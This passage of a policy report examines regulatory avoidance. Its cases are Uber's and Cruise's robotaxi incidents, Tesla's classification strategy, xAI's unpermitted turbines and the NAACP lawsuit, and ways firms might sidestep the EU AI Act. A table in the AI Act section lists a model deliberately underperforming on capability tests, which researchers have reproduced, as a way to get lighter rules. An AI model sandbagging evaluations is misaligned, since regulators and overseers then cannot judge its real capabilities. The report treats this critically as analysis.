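The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising operators badly and doing too little about "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked recordings from the camera facing the operator. The investigators found that Herzberg, who had taken methamphetamine, also contributed by crossing away from a crosswalk, as did Arizona's transport department by doing too little to oversee testing.

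The NTSB concluded that Arizona should review companies' safety plans before they start testing. It did not find that California's permit system would have saved Herzberg, and there is some reason to doubt that it would have. California had given Uber a permit a year before the crash. The California DMV required trained operators who watched the road, but Uber already forbade its own operators to use phones, and California did not require a second person in the car. The NTSB acknowledged that nobody had comprehensively studied whether state rules made testing safer.

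Pennsylvania's experience better shows what a review can find. After the crash, its transport department began asking companies how they would deal with tired or inattentive operators. For tests above 25 miles an hour, it wanted either a second operator or enhanced training. All six companies that applied had to supply more documents or explanations before they got a permit. But the scheme was voluntary, so a company in a hurry could have ignored it.

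Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests on 26 March, eight days after the crash and fifteen months after the cars left San Francisco. The suspension covered only Uber. When the NTSB published its report in November 2019, any other company could still test in Arizona as Uber had, with one operator in the car and without applying to the state.

### Driver assistance and the levels of automation

SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts driving systems into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must watch the road constantly. At Level 3 the human may look away but must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car needs no human within a defined area or set of conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere. California's autonomous-vehicle permits start at Level 3, so a manufacturer can sell a Level 2 system to any driver without a permit.

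A car's automation level depends on the job its designers give the human, so a Level 2 car may drive very well. The NTSB judged that Uber was aiming for Level 4, even though its car still needed an operator. Tesla classes Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the system it sells to car owners, as Level 2. Owners can therefore use it on ordinary roads without the training that California requires of test operators, and Tesla doesn't have to report each year how often the system hands over control.

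Tesla argues for the lighter treatment on the grounds that the driver remains responsible and can step in at any moment. But Uber's operator had made the same trip 73 times before the night she failed to step in. As a Level 2 system improves, drivers get less practice at catching its mistakes and expect fewer of them, so the supervision that justifies the lighter rules becomes less reliable.

The DMV has acted against Tesla's advertising but has let the Level 2 classification stand. In December 2025, after a long case, it found that Tesla had misled buyers about what its cars could do, and threatened a 30-day suspension of the company's licence to sell cars in California. It dropped the threat in February 2026, after Tesla had stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its marketing there.

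### Tesla in California and Texas

Since July 2025 Tesla has sold rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a person at the wheel supervising the system. Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla closely, reports in *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026) that California treats the service like a limousine company because every car has a human driver. This classification exempted Tesla from a state ban at airports. The California Public Utilities Commission kept some of its driverless programmes out of airports until 3 December 2026, when it voted 5–0 to let robotaxis in wherever the airport agrees. Tesla needed only San José airport's consent to operate there, which it got in October 2025.

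Tesla still has to pay someone to sit in every car, so the classification does not give it the main commercial benefit of a driverless service. To remove the driver in California, Tesla would need the permits Waymo has, and it has done little of the testing that leads to them. Reuters reported in 2025 that Tesla had recorded 562 miles of autonomous testing in the state since 2016, and none since 2019.

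Tesla launched its driverless service in Texas instead. In 2017 the Texas legislature had stopped cities from regulating self-driving cars and let companies run them without a state permit. Tesla opened its service on 22 June 2025 in about 20 square miles of Austin, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. By 2 December 2026 it covered 690 square miles, home to about 1.56 million people, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026).

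Texas now requires companies to get authorisation before running driverless cars commercially, under a 2025 law that it began enforcing in May 2026. The requirement is light, because companies get authorisation mainly by certifying that their cars meet the conditions, though officials can suspend it if the cars prove dangerous. Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026) reports that Tesla had 42 cars on the state's register in late May and 1,302 on 10 November, five more than Waymo. The register lists the cars a company is allowed to run, some of which may never have carried a passenger.

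Of Tesla's registered cars, 573 were Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla began offering public rides in them in Austin in September 2026. It was only after the launch that NHTSA asked whether the cars met federal standards, and it then gave Tesla more time to answer, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026). On 19 November Tesla extended the Cybercab service to Dallas.

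### Waymo and Cruise under California's permits

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, went through California's permits one at a time, so officials could look at how each step had gone before allowing the next. In 2018 it became the first company allowed to test there without a safety driver. In 2022 the CPUC let it charge for rides with a safety driver, and later that year let it offer free rides without one. It could charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco from August 2023, and it got permission to expand to Los Angeles in 2024.

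From 2020, Waymo was already carrying the public in driverless cars around Phoenix, Arizona. As with drug trials in Australia, a company could gain experience under lighter rules before expanding under stricter ones.

Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, received approval for paid driverless rides on the same day as Waymo in August 2023. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, which it did. On 2 October a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

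Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said the employees had neither shown nor mentioned the dragging, while Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that employees had tried to play the whole video but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. The firm also concluded that nobody had pointed out the dragging. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide, including in Texas and Arizona, where California's order had no force. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

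### What the permit added

| Company and state | Event | Time until officials stopped the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Uber in California, without the required permit | Launch on 14 December 2016 | 7 days |
| Uber in Arizona, where it needed no permit | Fatal crash on 18 March 2018 | 8 days |
| Cruise in California, with permits | Serious injury on 2 October 2023 | 22 days |

Arizona had hardly any rules for self-driving cars, yet it reacted to a crash faster than California, which had a full permit system. The comparison is a little unfair to California, because everyone knew at once that Uber's car had killed someone, whereas the DMV took days to learn the worst of what Cruise's car had done. Still, requiring permits evidently doesn't guarantee that officials will act quickly after an accident.

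The permit gave the DMV clear grounds for suspending Cruise, including that the company had misrepresented safety information, and let officials set conditions for its return. California's stages also kept fleets small while officials were still learning about the cars. Keeping fleets small matters more as companies grow. Waymo now provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, so if officials took 22 days to stop a dangerous fault in its cars, passengers could take about 1.6 million rides in the meantime. Companies can correct some software faults across a whole fleet overnight, but only after someone has found them.

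A low enough limit on fleet size can leave time to correct mistakes without keeping a company out. In August 2026 Nevada approved driverless services in the county that includes Las Vegas (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications*, 2026). The state allowed Tesla up to 5,000 cars in the first year, and Waymo and Aviari 1,000 each. Waymo's commercial fleet in the entire United States was just over 4,000 cars that October, so a limit of 5,000 is unlikely to restrain Tesla much.

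Keeping driverless cars off the road also does harm if they are safer than human drivers. In November 2026 a bill to allow them in Washington, D.C., failed on a 3–3 vote in a council committee. The bill would have capped their number at 800. Waymo had been testing in the city with safety drivers for two years. The bill's sponsor, Charles Allen, wanted rules in place beforehand so that the city would not repeat what he saw as its mistake with Uber and Lyft, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*.

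The opponents were worried mainly about jobs, so waiting for more safety evidence won't settle their objection. Ibrahim's *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs* cites research by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. If that holds in Washington, more people will be injured because of the delay. But the figure covers one company's cars after years of gradual expansion, so it is weak evidence about a newcomer's.

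### Federal attempts to speed things up

Federal officials are removing vehicle standards that block cars without manual controls. *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026 NHTSA granted its first exemption for commercial robotaxis that lack features such as steering wheels or pedals. In June the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). In October NHTSA proposed the same for manual turn-signal controls. If the agency adopts enough of these changes, manufacturers will be able to certify such cars themselves instead of waiting for an exemption.

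State permits would remain, since a strategy that the department published on 3 September left states in charge of licensing, registration and traffic law. NHTSA is also working on minimum standards for how well automated systems drive, which could fill the oldest gap in the federal rules, but it has not yet formally proposed them. Cities have less say than states or the federal government. San Francisco doesn't issue any of California's permits, and it took its complaints to Washington after traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power cut, according to DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*.

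Congress could override the states. On 10 February 2026 a House subcommittee voted 12–11 for the SELF DRIVE Act, which would set national safety requirements, preempt state laws on autonomous vehicles and allow cars without manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Manufacturers would have to prepare a "safety case", a documented argument that the system is safe enough. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, states could no longer block a manufacturer with a safety case from making or selling its vehicles, and could no longer enforce some of their own crash-reporting rules. States would keep their powers over traffic, registration and insurance.

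The Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, told the subcommittee that under the draft, companies would no longer be accountable to state and local governments. The full committee had not voted on the bill by June, according to CongressDocket. In late November the country still had no clear national safety rules for driverless vehicles.

A national requirement would stop companies from escaping a safety review by moving to another state, as Uber did. Its value would depend on whether federal officials examined each safety case before the cars went into service or just kept it on file. The requirement might also weaken a state that notices a problem first, because the state would receive fewer crash reports. It is unclear whether California could keep its driverless permits, since the bill protects making and selling these cars, while the permits govern their use on the road.

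## xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

AI data centres use so much electricity that a company can install the computers before it has enough power to run them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, avoided some of the wait for power by running dozens of trailer-mounted gas turbines without air permits, first in Memphis, Tennessee, and then across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Uber took its self-driving cars to Arizona because the state required no permit. Mississippi does require permits for power plants, but its regulator told xAI in writing that these turbines were exempt. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has been challenging that exemption in court since April 2026.

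### The permit a power plant needs

Since 1977 the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, has required a permit to build a major source of pollution. A plant like xAI's counts as major if it could emit at least 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. Because emissions can't be measured before a plant is built, regulators use its "potential to emit", the amount it could emit running at full capacity all year. The pollutants that matter most here are nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

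The applicant has to model how the pollution will spread and show that it won't push the surrounding air past national limits. The regulator then sets emission limits based on the "best available control technology", meaning the largest reduction it considers achievable after considering cost and energy use. For gas turbines, this is usually selective catalytic reduction, which turns NOx in the exhaust into nitrogen and water and can remove more than 90% of it. The public can read the application and object.

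States issue most of these permits under plans that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), Mississippi's plan requires a construction permit even for small stationary sources, with exceptions for fifteen categories, including recreational heaters and "mobile sources".

The exception for mobile sources makes sense for a builder who tows a generator from site to site and could hardly apply for a power-plant permit at each one. The law regulates such machines, which federal rules call "nonroad engines", mainly through standards for their manufacturers. A portable engine generally loses that status if it stays in one place for more than twelve months. On paper, a turbine on a flatbed trailer that will leave within a year is a little like the builder's generator. xAI relied on that similarity, which makes this a case of reclassification.

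### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

xAI leased the site of its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in March 2024. The NAACP says that sixteen turbines were powering it by August, and that by the end of March 2025 there were 35, with a combined capacity of 421 megawatts (MW). None had an air permit.

On 2 July 2025 the health department of Shelby County, which includes Memphis, permitted 15 turbines. xAI removed the other 20, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The permit requires the best available control technology and limits the 15 turbines to 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. When the county issued the permit, the first 16 turbines had been in place for about eleven months.

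The county had not been especially strict. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s xAI Under Fire In Memphis Over Gas Emissions* (2025) reports that the county classed the turbines as nonroad engines, and that the NAACP and the local group Young, Gifted & Green appealed the permit. xAI said it was following all the rules and called the appeal politically driven.

### Four days in July

xAI's second data centre, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis, but the company put its power plant about a mile away in Southaven. On 25 July 2025, just over three weeks after the Memphis permit, xAI's vice-president of operations, Brent Mayo, told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that the company planned to install turbines and believed it could do so without permits.

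The department agreed on 29 July in a two-paragraph letter. It called the turbines "mobile" because each would stay on a trailer, and "temporary" because each would be on site for less than twelve months. The first three arrived on 1 August.

The dates below come mostly from the complaint and from the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which cite emails between the state and the company's consultants. The July 2026 count is from Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, and the October count is from Mississippi Today.

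| Date | What happened in Southaven |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2025 | The state writes that the turbines need no permit |
| 1 August 2025 | Three turbines are on site |
| 22 August 2025 | xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech applies for a permit for a different, permanent set |
| 31 October 2025 | 18 temporary turbines are on site and at least nine are running |
| 18 December 2025 | 27 temporary turbines, with a capacity of 495 MW |
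| 11 March 2026 | The state permits 41 permanent turbines, with a capacity of 1,200 MW |
| 14 April 2026 | 33 temporary turbines; the NAACP sues |
| July 2026 | 59 temporary turbines |
| October 2026 | 69 temporary turbines |

The permit of March 2026 covers none of the temporary turbines, which are different models.

Fourteen of the first 27 turbines in Southaven were the same model as the 15 that Shelby County had just permitted. Shelby County capped emissions from its turbines, while Mississippi let the Southaven ones run without a permit. But Memphis had also let turbines run for months without permits, and Mississippi did require a permit for permanent turbines. The Southaven site may also have had ordinary advantages, such as being close to the data centre, so the timing alone does not show that xAI was shopping for a regulator.

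The twelve-month limit restrained the company less than it seemed to, because it applied to each turbine separately and every new turbine got its own twelve months. Mississippi Today also reports that the department let some turbines run for five more months because the permanent ones were late. By then a very large data centre depended on the temporary turbines, and enforcing the limit would have meant cutting its power.

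### Why the emissions figures differ

The NAACP's filings and later press reports give three different estimates of the temporary turbines' total emissions if they ran at full capacity all year. All three estimates come from the plaintiffs, and the court has made no finding on any of them. Limits from the two permits are included for comparison.

| Turbines | Capacity | NOx, tons a year | Type of figure |
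|---|---|---|---|
| 27 temporary, Southaven | 495 MW | 1,733 | Plaintiffs' estimate |
| 33 temporary, Southaven | Not stated | 2,508 | Plaintiffs' estimate |
| Temporary turbines in October 2026, Southaven | Not stated | More than 5,000 | Plaintiffs' estimate |
| 41 permanent, Southaven | 1,200 MW | 423 | Permit limit |
| 15 in Memphis | 195 MW | 87 | Permit limit |

The totals rose mainly because xAI kept adding turbines. But six extra turbines raised the estimate by 775 tons, or 129 tons each, while the first 27 averaged only 64 because 14 of them were small turbines with catalysts to remove NOx. If each of those 14 emits 5.8 tons a year, the average that the Memphis permit allows for the same model, the other 13 must account for about 127 tons each. Nearly all the estimated pollution therefore comes from larger turbines without catalysts, although the company's consultants told the state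 that these turbines inject water to reduce NOx.

The first 27 turbines could emit an estimated 3.5 tons a year per megawatt of capacity, while the permanent plant is legally limited to 0.35. Because this compares an estimate with a limit, the actual difference may not be exactly tenfold, but it is about what one would expect if most of the 27 turbines' capacity lacks catalysts.

The NAACP's own claim that the plant is by far the largest industrial source of NOx in the Memphis area is less well supported. It compares the plant's maximum emissions with the actual emissions of the next largest source, which were 743 tons in a recent year. The turbines would have to emit about 43% of their maximum to equal that. This is quite likely for a data centre that operates day and night, but the company's operating records would be better evidence.

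MZX Tech modelled the pollution from its permanent plant and found concentrations above a screening level as far as 20 kilometres away. Regulators use that level to decide whether a source needs closer study. Nobody had to model the temporary turbines' pollution before they started, although the NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines could emit four times as much NOx as the permanent plant. Neighbours also went without a prior review in which officials could have required catalysts. One of the NAACP's witnesses, a nurse who lived less than a mile from the plant, wore earplugs at night because of the noise and eventually moved away.

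### The NAACP's suit

Neither Mississippi nor the EPA took xAI to court, so enforcement depended on private plaintiffs. Under the *Citizen suits* section of the U.S. Code, any person may sue someone who builds a major source of pollution without the required permit. They may also sue over broken emission standards, but only after giving 60 days' notice, and only if neither the EPA nor the state is already "diligently prosecuting" its own case. Any penalty goes to the U.S. Treasury.

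The NAACP gave notice on 13 February 2026 and sued xAI and MZX Tech 60 days later. Six more turbines arrived during the notice period. The suit alleges that the companies lacked both the state construction permit and the federal permit for major sources. It also claims that the turbines could emit 19 tons of formaldehyde a year, above the 10-ton threshold for separate rules on hazardous pollutants.

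The main legal dispute is over the word "mobile", which Mississippi's plan doesn't define. The NAACP used the EPA's definition, under which a mobile source is a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine. The turbines don't carry anything or drive anywhere, so they could only be nonroad engines. But that category excludes any engine covered by the EPA's performance standards for stationary equipment, and those standards cover gas turbines above a certain size, which all of xAI's exceed. Under the standards, a turbine that doesn't propel itself while working is stationary even if it sits on a vehicle. The EPA restated this approach in a January 2026 rule.

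The turbines' size and installation support the same conclusion. Each of the smaller turbines is almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds. They stand on concrete pads and connect to gas pipes, water lines and transformers.

The NAACP argued that Mississippi's plan doesn't exempt "temporary" turbines from needing a permit. The plan lets the state issue special permits to facilities that will be at a site only temporarily, which would be unnecessary if they needed no permit. The NAACP warned that, with such an exemption, a company could rotate its turbines and enjoy "perpetual exemptions on an installment plan".

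xAI replied that the NAACP couldn't sue on its members' behalf and that states have primary responsibility for carrying out air standards, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). It also claimed that citizen suits are unconstitutional because only the executive branch may enforce federal law. The company's most sympathetic argument was that it had relied on the state's letter. Unlike Uber in San Francisco, xAI had asked the regulator first and received the answer it wanted, and businesses can't plan easily if a court may overturn such an answer a year later. On the other hand, the NAACP's members had no say in that answer, and a permit application would have given them one.

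### The Justice Department steps in

On 15 June 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then to end it (*The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, 2026). The Clean Air Act lets the federal government join any citizen suit. The department argued that this right includes the right to dismiss the suit, because Congress meant citizens to supplement official enforcement and not to seek penalties the government had chosen to forgo. It added that any other reading might violate the Constitution, which gives the executive branch the power to carry out the law.

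The department also said that a shutdown would threaten national security. The Pentagon uses a version of xAI's Grok model, and an official declared that it had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during a recent operation. Uber had asked its riders to pressure city officials, whereas xAI had a federal customer whose dependence on Grok became a reason to keep the turbines running.

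Mississippi also sided with xAI and warned of immediate disruption to the state's economy. Miller (2026), in *DOJ, Mississippi recast xAI pollution suit as fight over citizen enforcement*, saw this as an attempt to shift attention from whether xAI had broken the law to whether citizens may challenge a decision by state and federal authorities.

*EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, joined the motion in July. Six months earlier, the EPA had written that it treats portable turbines as stationary. The motion was about who may enforce the law, so it doesn't strictly contradict that position, but together the two left the EPA's own reading of the rule for someone else to enforce.

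The government's position would have been a large change, and the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Quick Takes* noted in June that no court had accepted the government's central argument. The Clean Air Act already lets officials block some citizen suits by diligently prosecuting the polluter themselves. If they could block any suit just by objecting, it is hard to see why Congress would have required diligent prosecution.

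### The rulings of October 2026

Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case on 19 October but refused to let it dismiss the suit. She found no "fairly possible" reading of the Act that gave it that power, and wrote that Congress meant to let people sue even when both governments decline to. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that she did not consider the national security concerns relevant. The Justice Department had told her that its reasons were not for the court to review.

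On 30 October the judge rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. The Vanguard USA reports that she ruled that the NAACP could sue, that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan, and that citizen suits were constitutional. She reasoned that citizens who sue in their own name over harm to themselves are not using the executive's power. Stan (2026) explains in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that she accepted that the state had "fairly notified" the company of its position but held that this position did not bind the court.

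Neither ruling established that xAI had broken the law. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim. The NAACP must still prove its facts. The lack of permits may be fairly easy to prove, since xAI argues that the turbines were exempt, not that they had permits. The emissions figures could take longer to resolve. The state's letter could still help xAI at the end of the case, because courts consider a company's good-faith efforts to comply when they set Clean Air Act penalties.

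The NAACP had asked on 6 May for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the turbines while the case continues. The court scheduled a hearing for 24 August but had not ruled by 30 October, almost six months after the request. The suit survived opposition from two governments but was too slow to stop the expansion. The number of turbines more than doubled between the filing of the suit and 30 October.

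On 30 November the federal government asked Judge Brown to let it appeal her refusal to dismiss the case, according to Setty (2026). A party normally has to wait until a case is over to appeal. The appeal would go to the Fifth Circuit, where several judges have already expressed concern about citizen suits and executive power, as Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* points out. They were dissenting, but the government has a better chance there than the October rulings alone would suggest. If it wins, the case could end without a final decision about the turbines.

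The outcome matters to other companies whose regulators have approved a doubtful exemption. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* concludes that a win for the plaintiffs would confirm that private enforcement can continue even after a state agency has approved an exemption. If the government wins, such an exemption would be much safer whenever federal officials support the company.

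### How much time xAI gained

The permit for the permanent turbines took 201 days, from the application on 22 August 2025 to the state's decision on 11 March 2026. If Mississippi had required a permit for the temporary turbines and taken equally long, xAI could not have started building for about six and a half months. Skipping that permit therefore saved at least that much time, and probably more, because officials seem to have hurried the permanent turbines' permit. In emails that the NAACP obtained, officials mention a "rush to get this permit finalized". The Clean Air Act allows regulators a year to decide on a complete application.

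The gain looks larger if xAI would otherwise have waited for the permanent plant. In August 2026 the company said it would remove the unpermitted turbines once that plant could replace them, which Tom's Hardware says could take at least a year. xAI gives July 2027 as the removal date, slightly earlier than that estimate implies. The temporary turbines were running by 31 October 2025, so they would have given xAI up to 21 months of power before the permanent plant could supply it. Most of those months have little to do with permits, because manufacturers can't keep up with demand for turbines. The Vanguard USA cites an Oak Ridge report that puts the wait for some large turbines at more than five years.

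xAI set up this route quickly. The state answered it in four days, and turbines were running within about three months. The closing lag, counted from 31 October 2025, had reached 13 months by the end of November 2026, and no authority had yet closed the route. If the turbines leave in July 2027, the lag would be 21 months, but xAI would be giving up the exemption after it no longer needed it.

The penalty may not matter much to a company of this size. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. From 1 August 2025 to 30 November 2026, one violation would come to

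486 × $124,426 ≈ $60 million.

xAI has announced a $20 billion investment in Southaven, according to IBTimes UK. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.3% of that, and penalties for several violations would still total only around 1%. An order to switch off the turbines would hurt the company far more, so the pending request for an injunction is the most important part of the case for people who live nearby.

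### Rules on power in Texas and Louisiana

Other states are changing how data centres get electricity, and the changes affect the incentive to bypass approvals in different ways. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals but exempted sites that supply their own power. The exemption is reasonable if the aim is to protect the grid, since a site with its own generators adds little to the load. However, it gives companies that can't wait another reason to bring in gas turbines. Air regulators, who are responsible for pollution from those turbines, would then have to review more plants for applicants in a greater hurry, and companies would gain more by claiming that a turbine is only temporary.

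Louisiana has tried to shorten the wait with a directive to fast-track approvals. A company gains less by looking for an exemption when it can get an answer quickly. In the invented example at the start of this report, the applicant waited for a twelve-month approval but went around a longer one. Louisiana would still have to check the same things in less time. If it checks fewer of them, every applicant gets a less thorough review, including those who would have waited for the full one.

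## The EU AI Act and rules that follow the market

An air permit depends on where a turbine stands, so xAI could deal with a different regulator by putting its power plant across a state line. Whether the European Union's AI Act applies depends mainly on where a company sells an AI product or where people use its results. That makes it a market access rule, like FDA drug approval, and a developer can't escape it just by moving. But the FDA examines a drug before it goes on sale, while the Act leaves most of the checking to the company that makes the product.

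The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, and general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products.

### Checks that companies carry out on themselves

The Act's strictest duties apply to AI systems it calls high-risk. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit and policing, and AI that is a safety part of a regulated product such as a medical device. Before selling one, the provider (the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name) must assess the risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, and make sure a person can oversee the system. It must then carry out a "conformity assessment" to confirm it has done all this.

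For most of the uses on the Act's list, the provider makes that assessment itself, signs a declaration and puts the system on sale. Providers need an outside body's approval only for some biometric systems and for products that already needed an outside check under older safety laws. A provider can also decide for itself that a system on the list isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, and that the high-risk duties therefore don't apply.

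General-purpose models don't need approval either. Their providers must document how the model works, publish a summary of the training material and adopt a copyright policy. If a model poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models, the provider must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The provider does not have to wait for the Commission to answer the notification.

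Companies that assess their own systems don't have to wait for approval, so they have much less reason to look for a faster route. Their own testing is also the only time to correct problems before sale. The remaining reason to avoid the rules is cost. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by up to 17%.

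The high-risk duties have not started yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses on the Act's list, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, as Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. A company can sell a hiring program in Europe today without meeting any of them. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin, unless the provider later changes their design significantly, so the delay gives companies sixteen more months to start selling a hiring program before the duties begin.

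### Why moving the developer is not enough

Under Article 2, the Act covers providers that put an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their work, if they are based in the EU. Providers and deployers based elsewhere are covered if people in the EU use the system's output.

If a company in Singapore makes a hiring program and sells it to an employer in Madrid, the Act covers the company as a provider on the EU market. The Act still covers the company if it keeps the program in Singapore, runs the Spanish applications through it and emails back a ranking, because the employer uses the output in Spain. According to the Act's preamble, one purpose of this rule is to prevent circumvention.

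The EU AI Act can legally apply to companies that European authorities have little practical power over. A large company with European customers and offices has a lot to lose from a fine, but a small developer with no staff or assets in Europe might ignore one. The authorities would then have to get app stores, hosting companies or business customers to drop its product.

### Avoiding the Act without breaking it

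Yew and colleagues searched the Act for "avoision", Leo Katz's word for conduct on the line between avoidance and evasion. They included a manoeuvre only if it seemed to comply with the letter of the law, ran against its purpose and saved the company something. They sorted the manoeuvres by whether they take a product outside the Act's scope, fit it into an exemption or move it to a category with lighter duties.

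A company might use a nominal human reviewer to argue that its product is out of scope. The Act defines an AI system partly by its autonomy, so a lender might have an employee click "accept" on each of the program's recommendations and argue that the program does nothing by itself. This argument looks weak, because the definition requires only "varying levels of autonomy" and lists recommendations among an AI system's outputs. A more elaborate version puts the reviewer outside the EU. The program gives its result to an employee in Singapore, who sends a decision to Madrid, and the company says that Europeans are using a human decision and not an AI output. Since people tend to rely too much on AI advice, the employee may change almost nothing.

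The research exemption is the easiest of the exemptions to stretch. It covers AI developed and used only for scientific research and development, but it doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. A company could run a product's early versions as a research project and later use the data or model in the product. Yew and colleagues compare this with Japan's use of a research exemption from whaling limits to kill about 330 whales a year. The Act also relaxes some duties for open-source AI without precisely defining an open-source licence, so a company might claim the exemption while withholding the documentation others would need to use its model.

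The compute threshold offers a way into a lighter category. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations computers do. A common estimate of that total is

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are short pieces of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens comes to 9.6 × 10²⁴, just under the line. Another trillion tokens would bring it to 10.2 × 10²⁴, just over, although the two models would be nearly identical. A developer could also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which can bring it close to the large model's performance with far less computation. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, which limits what a company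 gains by stopping just short of it. The largest developers pass the threshold by a wide margin, so stopping short mainly suits companies somewhat behind them.

Most of these manoeuvres were hypotheses when Yew and colleagues wrote. The researchers acknowledged that there was little documentation of anyone using them against the Act, and they relied on examples of similar conduct under other laws.

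| Target | Manoeuvre | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A human approves each output | Hypothesis; scholars describe a similar way around American rules for medical software |
| Scope | The company runs the system on servers abroad | Hypothesis; Google argued this under an Illinois privacy law, but a court refused to dismiss the case |
| Exemption | Product development counts as research | Hypothesis; research datasets have ended up in commercial products |
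| Exemption | A restricted model counts as open source | Observed in the industry, but not shown to be a response to the Act |
| Category | Training stops just below the compute threshold | Hypothesis |
| Category | A model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities | Researchers have produced this in experiments |
| Category | A provider presents an education product as general-purpose | Such products exist; Yew and colleagues say this may already be happening |
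| Category | A provider leaves legal duties to its customer | Hypothesis; Microsoft said schools were responsible for telling students about their data |

This evidence is much thinner than what economists have on the banks' conduits. Courts have yet to interpret most of the Act, and some of the arguments may fail when first tried. Yew and colleagues want lawmakers to state that adding a human or a layer of ordinary software doesn't take a system outside the Act's scope. They also want independent assessors to replace some self-assessment. The Act's drafters expected more outside assessment eventually, but thought there were too few experienced assessors to require it widely at the start. Requiring outside assessment would also bring back the wait for approval.

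### Local rule, evasion, cross-border rule

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) is about the contest between governments and companies over AI rules. This contest can be described as a game with three steps. A government makes a rule for activity on its own territory. Companies then move the regulated part of their work elsewhere and keep selling to that country's customers. The government responds with a rule that applies to anyone who serves its market, including from abroad.

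Cross-border rules are harder to escape than purely local ones, but they can split the world market. If thirty countries each write their own, a company that sells in all of them must follow thirty sets of requirements, some of which may conflict. Lancieri calls this a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. Countries with similar interests might agree on common rules as a club, but Lancieri expects differences of interest and the high stakes in AI to make agreement hard and push countries towards isolation.

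Companies also try to influence the rules at every step, so the steps don't always happen in order. A company that expects a cross-border rule may lobby against it before moving anything. The first two steps didn't happen with the AI Act, because its drafters covered foreign providers in the original law. Copyright is a better example of the whole sequence, because copyright laws are national and AI developers can copy the material they train on almost anywhere.

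### Getty Images v Stability AI

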